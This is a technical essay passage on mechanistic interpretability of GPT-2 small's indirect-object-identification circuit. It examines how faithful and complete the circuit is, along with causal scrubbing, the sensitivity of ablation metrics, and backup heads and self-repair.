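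Even the ordinary account of induction is incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested it in a small model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. In the minimal account, the query depends only on the current word, the key only on what a previous token head has written, and the value only on the word at the attended position. They scored it on a scale where 100% means it matches the model's loss on every example and 0% means it does no better than ignoring the induction heads. The minimal account scored 28.2%, which rose to 48.6% when they also let the first-layer heads process each of those words in place. These figures are for a much simpler model than GPT-2 small and for all kinds of text, so they do not measure heads 5.5 and 6.9. But they are a reason to doubt that calling a head an induction head fully explains how it works.

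The fuzzy heads' labels have the weakest support. Head 0.10 failed the random-token test for duplicate token heads, though on ordinary text it does attend from a repeated name to an earlier occurrence. In 2026, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reassigned the labels by score, and only heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 lost theirs.

Other researchers tend to drop these caveats when they use the circuit. *S^3martCirc* (2026), which presents a method for finding circuits automatically, describes the 2022 result as a verified ground truth and a reliable reference. It compares methods by the percentage of the circuit's nodes they recover. A method therefore scores lower for leaving out head 5.8, whether or not that head belongs in the circuit.

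### From 144 heads to three steps

Each stage of the summary makes the explanation easier to take in and leaves something out:

| Stage | Size | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in GPT-2 small | 144 | The MLPs, and the computation inside each head |
| Heads in the circuit | 26, or 1.1% of head-position pairs | What the other 118 heads contribute |
| Functional classes | 7 | Differences between heads in the same class |
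| Steps | 3 | The negative and backup heads, the two signals, and how the S-inhibition heads choose where to attend |

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, or 18%. The figure of 1.1% makes the first reduction look more drastic than it is, because it counts each head separately at each token position, and each head in the circuit acts at only one. A 16-token prompt has 144 × 16 = 2,304 head-position pairs, of which the circuit uses 26. Both percentages are correct, but the 1.1% figure changes with the length of the prompt.

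Even the starting count of 144 heads depends on treating each head as a single unit. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, can also score each channel of a head's output. GPT-2 small has 64 channels per head, or 9,216 in all. A circuit at that level could show that only some of a head's output matters for IOI, but nobody could take in such a list at a glance. Every level of the summary omits the MLPs, though the model cannot do the task without them.

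Grouping the heads into classes hides how much heads in the same class differ in their effect. When the team switched off all four S-inhibition heads in the circuit, the logit difference was 0.24. Turning only head 8.10 back on raised it to 1.01, while turning only head 7.3 back on raised it to 0.43.

The grouping also hides most of the connections. In the class diagram, a single arrow joins the duplicate token heads to the S-inhibition heads. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) wrote out the full circuit, with separate queries, keys and values for each head and with the MLPs included. It connected every member of each class to every member of the next, for a total of 1,041 connections. The 2022 experiments did not test each connection separately and often patched a whole class at once, so the arrow between two classes is better supported than any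 particular connection between two heads.

The final reduction, from seven classes to three steps, loses the most detail. Wang and colleagues match the three steps to three major classes, the duplicate token, S-inhibition and name mover heads. The previous token and induction heads help detect repetition. The other ten of the 26 heads, two negative name movers and eight backups, are not part of any step. Omitting the backups is reasonable if the question is what the undamaged model does, but omitting the negative heads is harder to justify, since they are active on ordinary prompts and change the quantity the circuit is supposed to explain.

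The steps also match the classes only loosely. The paper describes the first step as identifying all the names in the sentence, which are Mary, John and John in the example. But the duplicate token heads respond to repeated tokens in general, whether or not these are names, and the only repeated name in this prompt is John, so they do not identify all the names. Detecting the repetition belongs to the second step, and no class in the circuit has the function of distinguishing names from other words. Some of that work may happen in the name movers, which attend to names, or in the early MLPs, which the team did not study.

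The three steps can still be accurate as a description of the model's usual answers. They are easy to hold in mind, so they provide the overview that a surveyable explanation needs. But most of the checking happened at the level of heads and classes. To confirm the second step, a person has to translate it back into claims about S-inhibition heads and signals, which are not equivalent to "remove the name".

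### The choice of task

The team made a "streetlight" choice of an easy case because they expected that algorithmic tasks consist of discrete steps and that a single circuit is more likely to carry out such tasks.

The choice of task affects what the case can show about surveyable explanation. Wang and colleagues write that they picked IOI partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm". A short description of the task was therefore a condition for studying it, not a discovery about GPT-2 small. The open question was whether the model's parts would correspond to any such description.

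The experiments left some room for results the team did not expect. When the paper explains its choice of task, it gives a grammatical rule, which is to predict the name that is not the subject of the last clause. The three steps rely on repetition instead, so a system could follow them without identifying any subject. The two rules agree on every IOI prompt, but they no longer agree if an extra sentence repeats Mary's name. If the team had simply read their own solution into the model, they would probably have reported the grammatical rule. The position signal is even further from how people would describe their own reasoning, which makes it some of the better evidence that the experiments detected something about the model.

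The method also narrows the choice of task. Path patching needs pairs of prompts that line up word for word and differ only in the information under study. These are easy to make for IOI, because the experimenter can swap one single-token name for another, but harder to make for much of ordinary language. *CircuitKIT*, which has IOI among its 16 built-in tasks, now automates this selection. Before it searches for a circuit in a new dataset, it checks whether the paired prompts have equal numbers of tokens, whether the answer is a single token, and whether the model is right often enough. It then rates the dataset green, yellow or red, with red meaning unsuitable. These checks are sensible for anyone who wants a clean result, but the circuits researchers publish will come disproportionately from behaviours that pass them.

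It is also unclear how much explaining one task helps with explaining the next. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) points out that if every task had its own separate circuit, a full collection of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model. The explanation of each task could then be surveyable without making the whole model so. The class labels reduce this risk somewhat, since a duplicate token head that works on random tokens could plausibly serve many tasks.

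The result may also depend on the choice of model. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, the team again found that only a small set of heads directly influenced the logits on the same task. Some of these heads attended to neither name, which the team took as a sign of more complex behaviour than that of the name movers in GPT-2 small.

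## Whether the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour

Path patching shows that a head affects the answer while the rest of the model is working, but not that the 26 heads are enough to produce the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore ran the circuit by itself and compared its results with the full model's. They judged the circuit on faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and acknowledge that it fails the hardest tests.

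### Running the circuit by itself

To run a circuit *C*, the team gives the model an IOI prompt and replaces the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the ABC prompts. *F*(*C*) is the mean logit difference that results, and *F*(*M*) is the mean for the full model. The faithfulness score is the gap between them, so lower is better:

|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|

*Interpretability in the Wild* found a gap of 0.46 between the circuit and the full model in mean logit difference, the amount by which the right name's logit exceeds the wrong one's. The full model's mean is 3.56, so the circuit's is about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. On a typical prompt, the circuit makes the right name about 22 times as probable as the wrong one, compared with 35 times for the full model.

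Other figures exist for the same circuit. In the original paper's appendix, the entry for removing head 9.9 alone implies that the intact circuit's logit difference was 2.62, only 74% of the model's. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, cite a gap of 0.2 between the model and the circuit, which would put the circuit at 94%. The original paper went through several versions, so these numbers may belong to slightly different circuits or samples.

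Researchers also have no agreed threshold for calling a circuit faithful. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) requires at least 85% and does not count anything below that as a circuit. A score of 87% would pass and 74% would fail, but the comparison is loose because the paper measures faithfulness by a different method.

The 13% shortfall weakens the claim that the explanation is accurate, but it doesn't make the explanation harder to check. The description slightly overstates what the 26 heads do, and anyone with the model can run those heads and measure by how much.

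### Two circuits joined by OR

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that contains two identical, separate circuits, *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub>, either of which is enough for the model to get the right answer. A researcher who finds only *C*<sub>1</sub> will measure perfect faithfulness, but will wrongly predict that switching off *C*<sub>1</sub> destroys the behaviour, because *C*<sub>2</sub> can still do the task. Wang and colleagues found a real example of this in the backup name mover heads.

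Their second criterion, completeness, requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same heads. For every set *K* of heads in the circuit, this incompleteness score should be small:

|*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)|

Here *C* \ *K* means the circuit without the heads in *K*. In the imaginary model, a researcher can expose the omission by choosing *K* = *C*<sub>1</sub>, because the circuit then has no heads left while the model still does the task.

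The third criterion, minimality, guards against padding. For every head *v* in the circuit, there must be some set *K* of other heads such that removing *v* makes a clear difference once *K* has gone:

|*F*(*C* \ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* \ *K*)|

Without the set *K*, this test would exclude every redundant part. Removing a piece of *C*<sub>1</sub> changes nothing while *C*<sub>2</sub> is working, but destroys the behaviour if *C*<sub>2</sub> has already been removed. The two circuits together are therefore minimal as well as complete.

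A circuit of 26 heads has 2<sup>26</sup> subsets, or about 67 million, so the team could test only a sample. They first tried ten random sets and then each class of heads as a whole. The incompleteness scores were all small, which suggested that the circuit was complete. They then searched for bad cases with a greedy procedure, which repeatedly draws ten of the circuit's heads at random and adds the one with the largest effect to *K*. This search found sets with incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's logit difference. This percentage measures disagreement, and it matches the earlier 87% only by coincidence.

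The sets that the greedy search found mix heads from different classes. One contains two name movers (9.9 and 9.6), two heads from the induction class (5.8 and 5.5) and a previous token head (2.2). The team could not say what such a combination means. All four sets in the appendix include at least one head from each of the previous token and induction classes. This might mean the circuit misses something about how the model detects repetition, but four sets are too few to tell, and the team left the matter to future work.

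The greedy result counts against both the accuracy and the checkability of the explanation. The circuit and the model can behave very differently when the same few heads are removed from both. A person can disprove completeness by finding one such set of heads but can't confirm it by checking every set, whereas Appel and Haken's program did check all 1,478 of its configurations. Because these sets include heads from more than one class, a reader also can't trace the failure to any one of the three steps.

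Later researchers have mostly settled for an easier test. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines completeness by a single knockout, which in the notation used here is

Completeness(*C*) = (*F*(*M* \ *C*) − *F*(∅)) / (*F*(*M*) − *F*(∅))

where *F*(∅) is the score with everything ablated. A perfect circuit scores 0, because removing it leaves nothing that can do the task. This amounts to checking the one case *K* = *C*. It would catch the researcher who found only *C*<sub>1</sub>, but it would miss any disagreement that appears only when part of the circuit is gone, as with the greedy sets. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses a similar single knockout and calls it necessity. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) keeps the 2022 definition for a task about arithmetic, but the researchers picked the sets *K* by hand.

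The circuit did better on minimality. For each of the 26 heads, the team found a set *K* of other heads in the circuit such that, once *K* is removed, removing the head as well changes the logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's. With the other two duplicate token heads already removed, removing 0.1 lowers the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60, a change equal to 37% of the full model's. But for the backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, the largest change the team found was a fall from 0.45 to 0.41.

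The minimality test is easy to pass, because the experimenter may choose whichever *K* makes the head look most important and the formula counts a change in either direction. After the team removed 9.9 and 10.0, removing the third name mover, 9.6, raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. Head 9.6 therefore passes, although a reader would expect removing a name mover to lower the logit difference. Testing parts one at a time also cannot rule out that some smaller combination would do just as well, a limit that *Circuit Condensation* (2026) raises for single connections. Minimality establishes the least of the three criteria, but it is the easiest to check, because a reader can repeat all 26 comparisons from the appendix.

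### The naive circuit

For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a "naïve" circuit of 13 heads, half the number in the full circuit. It has the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, the two previous token heads, two duplicate token heads and two induction heads. It leaves out the backup heads, the negative name movers and the three fuzzy heads.

The naive circuit scored 0.1 on faithfulness and the full circuit scored 0.46, where a lower score means a closer match to the model. The naive circuit's logit difference was within 3% of the model's, while the full circuit's was off by 13%. Even if the two scores are comparable, as the paper says, faithfulness gives no reason to choose the full circuit over the naive one.

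The likely reason is that errors in opposite directions cancel. The negative name movers lower the logit difference, and when the team removed both of them from the full circuit, the difference rose to 4.07, above the model's 3.56. Leaving out heads that favour the correct name lowers it. A circuit that omits some heads of each kind can therefore score close to the model while missing heads that contribute to the model's score. This is an inference from the minimality figures, because the paper doesn't break down the naive circuit's score in this way.

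The completeness tests partly separated the two circuits. When the team removed random sets of heads, or whole classes of heads, from both the model and the naive circuit, the model kept working much better. The full circuit passed these tests. But the greedy search found similarly large failures in both circuits, so the completeness evidence for preferring the full circuit comes from the less demanding tests.

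A circuit that omits the negative name movers can score better than one that includes them, and this matters more for surveyability than the missing 13%. A reader who runs the circuit with and without these heads will get scores that anyone can reproduce, but the scores will not show whether the heads belong in the explanation. *CircuitKIT* addresses the same problem when it validates search algorithms on IOI. It compares the heads that each algorithm finds with the 2022 list, because a high score alone would not show that the algorithm had found the right components.

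Despite this result, the three-step summary is incomplete because it omits the negative heads, which are active on ordinary prompts even if the average is correct without them.

### Comparison with random circuits

If 13 heads can do as well as 26, a faithfulness score needs a standard of comparison. Shi and colleagues provided one with a set of statistical tests, which they applied to six published circuits. Two came from small models that researchers had compiled from a known program, so the right circuit was known in advance. The other four, including the IOI circuit, came from trained models.

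They began with three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** If the circuit is as good as the model, each should have the higher logit difference on about half of the prompts. The researchers allowed anything from 40 to 60%. The IOI circuit came out ahead on only 24%.
- **Independence.** If the circuit contains everything that matters for the task, then what remains after its removal should have scores unrelated to the intact model's. For IOI the scores were still related (*p* = 0.01).
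- **Minimality.** Removing any one connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and took out pieces of them. Some of the IOI circuit's own connections mattered no more than these.

The compiled circuits passed all three tests and the IOI circuit failed all three. The equivalence test is strict because it ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that did slightly worse than the model on every prompt would fail it completely. No circuit from a trained model passed it, but the IOI circuit came closest, since the other three outperformed their models on 10% of inputs or fewer.

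The IOI circuit also did well on a less strict test. Shi and colleagues built random circuits of various sizes and found that it was significantly more faithful than those containing 90% of the model, so the choice of heads was far from luck. Random circuits of equal size are much easier to beat, as in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, where all 75 circuits outrank their 100 random counterparts.

The researchers found that knocking out the IOI circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model when the replacement values came from prompts with different names. This did not happen when the replacement values were zeros. They concluded that the damage from a knockout is not enough by itself to judge any circuit.

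They also found that they could delete about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, which would be about 200 of the 1,041 in the full diagram, with little effect on its faithfulness. This is compatible with the 2022 minimality result, because Wang and colleagues tested heads rather than connections and could choose a favourable *K* for each. A head can matter even if several of its connections do not. As the researchers deleted more connections, faithfulness sometimes rose and sometimes fell, which they attributed to complications such as the negative heads.

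These findings count against the accuracy of the wiring diagram, but they do little to limit how well a person can check it, because the minimality test lets them examine a single arrow and cross it out if it fails the test.

### Causal scrubbing

The original faithfulness test checks only part of what the diagram shows. It keeps the right heads switched on at the right positions, but lets them influence each other along any route, including routes that aren't in the diagram. It also doesn't check whether each head does what it is supposed to do. Redwood developed a stricter method, *causal scrubbing*, which it describes as an algorithm for testing formal hypotheses about how a network produces a behaviour.

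The researcher first states a hypothesis about which information each part of the model uses. The algorithm then replaces everything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with values from other inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be about as good as before. For example, if a part supposedly detects only whether a number is even, its value on 4 should be interchangeable with its value on 10. To test paths as well as parts, the algorithm treats each path from input to output as separate, so it can feed the real prompt to the paths in the hypothesis and a different prompt to all the others.

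Alexandre Variengien, a co-author of the 2022 paper, applied causal scrubbing to the IOI circuit and posted the results in a comment under the companion post. Paths in the circuit received the real prompt, while all other paths received a prompt from the same template with random names.

In his first experiment, he left the MLPs free on every path of the circuit, as the paper had done, and restricted only the attention heads. The mean logit difference was 1.85, or 50% of the original. In the second, the heads in the circuit could influence each other only directly, and the name movers' keys and values could take input only from the first MLP layer at the positions of the two names. He still left some inputs unrestricted, including the queries of the S-inhibition heads, which the paper had not explained. The mean fell to 0.83, or 22% of the original.

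The standard deviations across prompts were 57 percentage points in the first experiment and 64 in the second. Variengien used 100 prompts, so the standard error of each average is about 6 points, and both averages are clearly below 87%. The comment gives the same absolute spread, 2.127, for both experiments, which doesn't fit the two percentages, so one of the figures may be a mistake. If the logit differences were roughly normally distributed, the scrubbed model would favour the wrong name on about a fifth of prompts in the first experiment and more than a third in the second, compared with 0.7% for the intact model.

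Variengien gives two reasons for the drop from 87%. Substituting values from another prompt does more damage than substituting averages, and causal scrubbing selects paths, whereas the earlier test selected heads. In the earlier test, the induction heads' output could still reach the name movers along any path. The comment does not separate the two effects, so it is unclear how much of the 87% came from paths missing from the diagram.

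He says he does not really know how to interpret the numbers. His best guess is that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the behaviour, but that many more paths matter and cannot be described briefly. The results lowered his opinion of the explanation, though not enough to make him seriously question the paper's claims.

If that guess is correct and the missing half consists of many small contributions, surveyable explanation in particular has a problem. Researchers could add a single missing step, but with many small contributions, every gain in accuracy makes the account longer, until nobody can hold it in mind. The results are better for the explanation's checkability than for its accuracy, because causal scrubbing tests the diagram's routes, which the first test did not.

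Causal scrubbing can also miss errors. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023) tested it on artificial networks whose workings were already known. It recognised correct hypotheses and could measure how wrong others were. But the paper also describes two cases in which a wrong hypothesis passed because the scrubbed model did better on some inputs and worse on others, and the differences cancelled out in the average. Something similar probably explains the naive circuit's good score. A low score under causal scrubbing, like Variengien's, is therefore more informative than a high one.

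Full causal scrubbing also takes a lot of compute, because the number of separate paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits (2025)* validates its circuits by mean ablation and leaves full causal scrubbing to future work, though it repeats three objections to mean ablation from the causal scrubbing work: the method can push a model into states it doesn't normally enter, can have unpredictable effects, and removes variation the model may depend on.

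### How the choice of ablation changes the score

The gap between 87% and 50% raises the question of how much any of these scores owes to the way researchers measure it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into an ablation experiment. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. They then varied the method on the IOI circuit:

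| Wang and colleagues' test | Alternative | Effect of the alternative on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate whole heads | Ablate single connections | Much higher |
| Replace with an average | Replace with values from an ABC prompt | Lower |
| Distinguish token positions | Ignore token positions | Lower |
| About seven ABC prompts per template | More ABC prompts | Higher |
| Average first, then take the percentage | Take a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

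When an experimenter ablates a head (a node), every later part of the model receives the replacement value. When they ablate a connection (an edge), only one later part receives it, and the rest still receive the head's real output. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as heads joined by connections, but tested it by ablating heads.

Miller and colleagues think the version with single connections and specific token positions best matches the 2022 hypothesis. Its median score was well over 100%, which means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the model does. A score below 0% means that it favours the wrong name. Either result is a failure if the aim is to reproduce the model. Miller and colleagues suggest that scores like these would have given the 2022 team much less confidence in the circuit, and might have led them to include different connections.

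A finer test does not always raise the score. Variengien also restricted the circuit to its own routes, though by a different procedure, and the circuit's score fell to half of the model's. The second row is also uncertain, because the drop in score when ABC values replaced averages was statistically significant for heads but not for connections.

The order of averaging sounds like a bookkeeping detail, but it can change the verdict. The 2022 paper divides one average by another:

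*E*[circuit's logit difference] / *E*[model's logit difference]

The alternative is to average the ratios:

*E*[circuit's logit difference / model's logit difference]

In an invented example with two prompts, the model's logit difference is 5 on the first and 0.5 on the second, while the circuit's is 4 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5 / 2.75, or 91%. Averaging the two per-prompt ratios, 80% and 200%, gives 140%. A researcher using the first method would report that the circuit falls a little short of the model, while one using the second would report that the same circuit overshoots by a wide margin.

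Miller and colleagues argue that faithfulness scores are not entirely arbitrary, because some of the choices behind them have a right answer. If researchers describe a circuit by its connections, they should test it by ablating connections, and if they specify token positions, the test should take those positions into account. Where there is no right answer, the choice of ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform.

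They show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its workings are known exactly. At each point in a string of letters, it outputs the proportion of letters so far that are *x*. One connection in this model matters only because it carries information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with one from another input therefore changes nothing, and by this test the connection does not belong in the circuit. Replacing the value with zero destroys the position information, so under that test the connection does belong. Both circuits are correct for the same prompts, and a researcher can choose between them only by deciding whether working out positions is part of the task.

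The same decision arises with IOI, where zero ablation would require the circuit to determine that a name comes next, but mean ablation would not.

This reply is convincing for the choice between zeros and averages, because they leave different information in the model. It is less convincing for some of the other rows. Adding ABC prompts only improves the estimate of the same average, and dividing before averaging doesn't change the task the model performs. The sensitivity is therefore partly a matter of definition and partly due to unstable measurement.

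The instability makes the circuit harder to check, since two careful people can test it and disagree. Stating the method solves most of this problem. "These 26 heads perform IOI" is too vague to check, but a person can check that the 26 heads, each at its own position, recover 87% of the mean logit difference when every other head outputs its average over ABC prompts. However, this claim is longer than the one most readers take away and narrower than the three-step summary.

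### Single prompts

Even with a fixed method, the circuit matches the model better on some prompts than on others. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. A few outliers scored in the tens of thousands of per cent, but these scores mean little because they arise when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. For example, if the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%. The wide spread across the middle half is more serious. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case alongside the average.

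The model's own logit difference also varies, by about 40%, which Wang and colleagues could not explain in 2022. Variengien, who put the figure at around 30% in a comment, suspects that different names activate different structures inside GPT-2 small. ronakrm's figures are consistent with an effect of names. When Lisa is the subject, the mean logit difference is only about 1.8 for most indirect objects, roughly half the overall mean that Wang and colleagues reported.

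If the circuit's logit difference varied in proportion to the model's, the percentage it recovers would stay about the same across prompts, and variation in the model would not count against the circuit. The percentage does vary, so whatever makes some prompts easier than others for GPT-2 small lies at least partly outside the 26 heads, or in how the ablated heads' averages interact with them.

Some of the variation is systematic. Miller and colleagues found higher scores on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts such as the Mary and John sentence. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for circuits found by an algorithm. In one comparison, all four circuits, including the one derived from ABBA prompts, scored below zero on ABBA prompts and higher on BABA prompts.

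GPT-2 small may also process the two orders differently. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces the circuit for one prompt at a time. In both orders, the model uses a signal that the indirect object is a proper noun, but on the BABA prompt another pathway, associated with the second item, also uses this signal. If the processing does differ, a single diagram would be a compromise between the two orders.

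The headline figure is therefore accurate for the average prompt but may be well off for a particular one. Averaging also makes the explanation harder to check in practice. A reader usually tests it by working through the Mary and John sentence, but an average over 15 templates in two orders cannot confirm that the circuit matches the model on that sentence. The reader would have to run the circuit on it, and on each other sentence they cared about.

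## Backup heads and causes that act only when others fail

Wang and colleagues knew before they devised the completeness test that GPT-2 small can still give the answer without the heads that write it. They had knocked out all three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) to check whether other heads were doing the same job. The logit difference fell by only 5%, which left the right name about 29 times as probable as the wrong one, compared with 35 times before. Anyone who knew only the rest of the circuit would have expected the model to lose most of its preference for "Mary".

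### What changes after the knockout

The team repeated path patching on the damaged model to find out which heads were now writing the answer. Several heads that had previously raised the logit difference only slightly had become the main contributors. The two negative name movers worked less strongly against the right name, and one of them, 10.7, even began to favour it. Both changes help the model recover.

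Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the knockout on their own prompts, where the mean logit difference was 2.57. Removing the name movers reduced it by only 0.28, or 11%, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise mattered, they removed the name movers again but held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, about half of what the backups had gained. By subtraction, this left about 1.72, or two-thirds of the original. The eight heads therefore account for part of the recovery, but other parts of the model must contribute too.

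### Eight heads with one label

Before the knockout, the eight heads in the backup class behave in four different ways:

| Heads | Behaviour in the intact model | Can the knockout change what they write? |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | Resembles a name mover | No |
| 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Resemble name movers | Yes |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Attend equally to both names and copy both | Yes |
| 11.2 | Attends more to S1 and favours the subject's name | Yes |
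| 9.7 | Attends to S2 | No |

The last column follows from the order in which the model computes. All 12 heads in a layer read the same vector, and none receives the others' output. Switching off 9.6 and 9.9 therefore cannot change what 9.0 and 9.7 write, and neither can switching off 10.0, which is a layer later. The measured effect of 9.0 and 9.7 on the logits can still change, because later MLPs and the final rescaling act on the whole vector. But since their own output stays the same, these heads aren't backups in the ordinary sense of parts that start working when another part fails.

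The paper also gives two descriptions of 9.7. In the main text, one of the eight heads seems to track the subjects of clauses and copy the name at S2. According to the appendix, 9.7 attends to S2 and "writes negatively", which would lower that name's logit. The appendix's description is more plausible, because copying the name would reduce the logit difference, and the team chose these heads for raising it.

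A single name for all eight heads is therefore misleading. Head 9.0 looks like a weak name mover that the team could have put in the main class, while 11.2 normally favours the wrong name and helps only after the knockout. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study this variety thoroughly. They add that the exact choice of heads makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour, which is reassuring about its scores but does not justify giving the heads a shared name.

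Gong and colleagues define a backup more carefully. They remove each head twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows:

growth = (effect of removing the head once the name movers are gone) − (effect of removing it while they are present)

A head that always matters scores about zero, as does a head that never matters. Ranking heads by this score placed a documented backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time. The best standard importance score computed on the intact model did so 67% of the time, where 50% is chance. The result depends on removing the name movers in particular. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal did as much damage, and the 16 closest matches revealed the backups no better than chance.

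However, the eight heads with the most growth are not quite the eight in the 2022 class. Holding the heads with the most growth at their normal outputs after the knockout lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented eight. The 2022 list is thus a good first approximation to the heads that compensate, but not a definitive list.

### The dropout hypothesis and the Hydra effect

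Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero. A model trained this way cannot rely on any single part, so it would plausibly learn spare ones.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a Chinchilla-family model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, which Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner professionally plays, and replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They then compared two measures of a layer's importance, how much it adds directly to the top answer's logit and how much that logit falls when the layer is ablated.

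The researchers expected ablating a layer to lower the top answer's logit by at least the layer's direct contribution, since ablation could also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, the drop was smaller. After an ablation, a later attention layer often increased its contribution, and late MLP layers, which usually lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. These two effects were strongest in the middle layers, where together they made up for about 70% of the loss. The Hydra effect is named after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off, although here the replacement is only partial.

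The paper's claim to disprove the dropout hypothesis is too strong for GPT-2 small. A model can develop compensation without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary, but it may still have contributed in a model trained with it. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that GPT-2 small compensated more and more for the loss of head 9.9 as it was trained further on IOI prompts. The study suggests that dropout and the general strengthening of the circuit produced more backup heads over time. Since it followed a single head and did not vary dropout, its result cannot separate the two causes. Training the same model with and without dropout would be a better test.

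McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break a component by accident, in which case a model with backup components would do better during training, even though nobody removes components when the model is in ordinary use. They call this "natural dropout" and present no evidence for it.

They also give a small model of why a failed ablation is ambiguous. Let a part's output *x* normally equal the input *u*, and let the final output be

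*y* = *x* + *f*(*x*, *u*)

where *f* is everything later parts do in response. If *f* = −*x*, later parts erase whatever the first part writes, and *y* is always 0. If *f* is 0 when *x* = *u* and *u* otherwise, later parts do nothing until the first part fails and then supply the missing value, so *y* is always *u*. Setting *x* to zero leaves *y* unchanged in both cases. A researcher who sees only this result cannot tell whether the part's work never reached the output or whether something else replaced it.

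### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing an entire layer is drastic, and prompts about facts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated one head at a time in Pythia-1B, an open model, on a million tokens of its training text, and repeated the experiment on other models. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct contribution whose loss does not show up in the final logit:

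self-repair = (change in logit) − (change in the head's direct contribution)

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the model overcompensated, so removing a useful head raised the correct token's logit. Rushing and Nanda doubted that any single mechanism explained this and examined three possible contributors.

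The simplest involves no other head. Before GPT-2 small or Pythia computes logits, it divides the final vector by a measure of its size. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the model makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If *S* is the divisor before the ablation and *S*′ the divisor after it, then

change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × (change in direct contribution)

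Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the ratio *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the 0.5 lost. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they warn that this figure is only a rough guide.

This mechanism should matter less for IOI, because the standard measure is a difference between two logits. The same 2% rescaling adds only 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.56. Gong and colleagues confirmed that rescaling was not the main cause. When they kept the divisors at their normal values, the documented backups still showed about 80% of their growth.

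The second contributor is the erasure McGrath and colleagues had found in MLPs. If a head adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7*x* in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this effect to a few neurons on each prompt. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases they examined. But the neurons differed between prompts. For one head in a small Pythia model, no single neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

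The last idea, which Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, applies most directly to the backup heads. Under this hypothesis, many layers may each be able to improve the current guess at the next word. The first head that can copy the name does so, and later heads that read its output don't copy the name again. If someone removes that first head, its output is missing from the vector a later head reads, so the later head copies the name. Two observations support this. Backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, with no heads removed. And when Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the vector that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying the name. But previous token heads and induction heads did not seem to have replacements, so the hypothesis may hold only for some jobs.

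"Backup" therefore describes how these heads behave on IOI prompts relative to three particular heads, but it is a poor description of what they do in general.

### Spare parts or counterweights

In McGrath and colleagues' formula for self-repair, the later part contributes nothing until the earlier part fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue instead, in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, that the later part opposes the earlier one all the time and that ablation removes this opposition.

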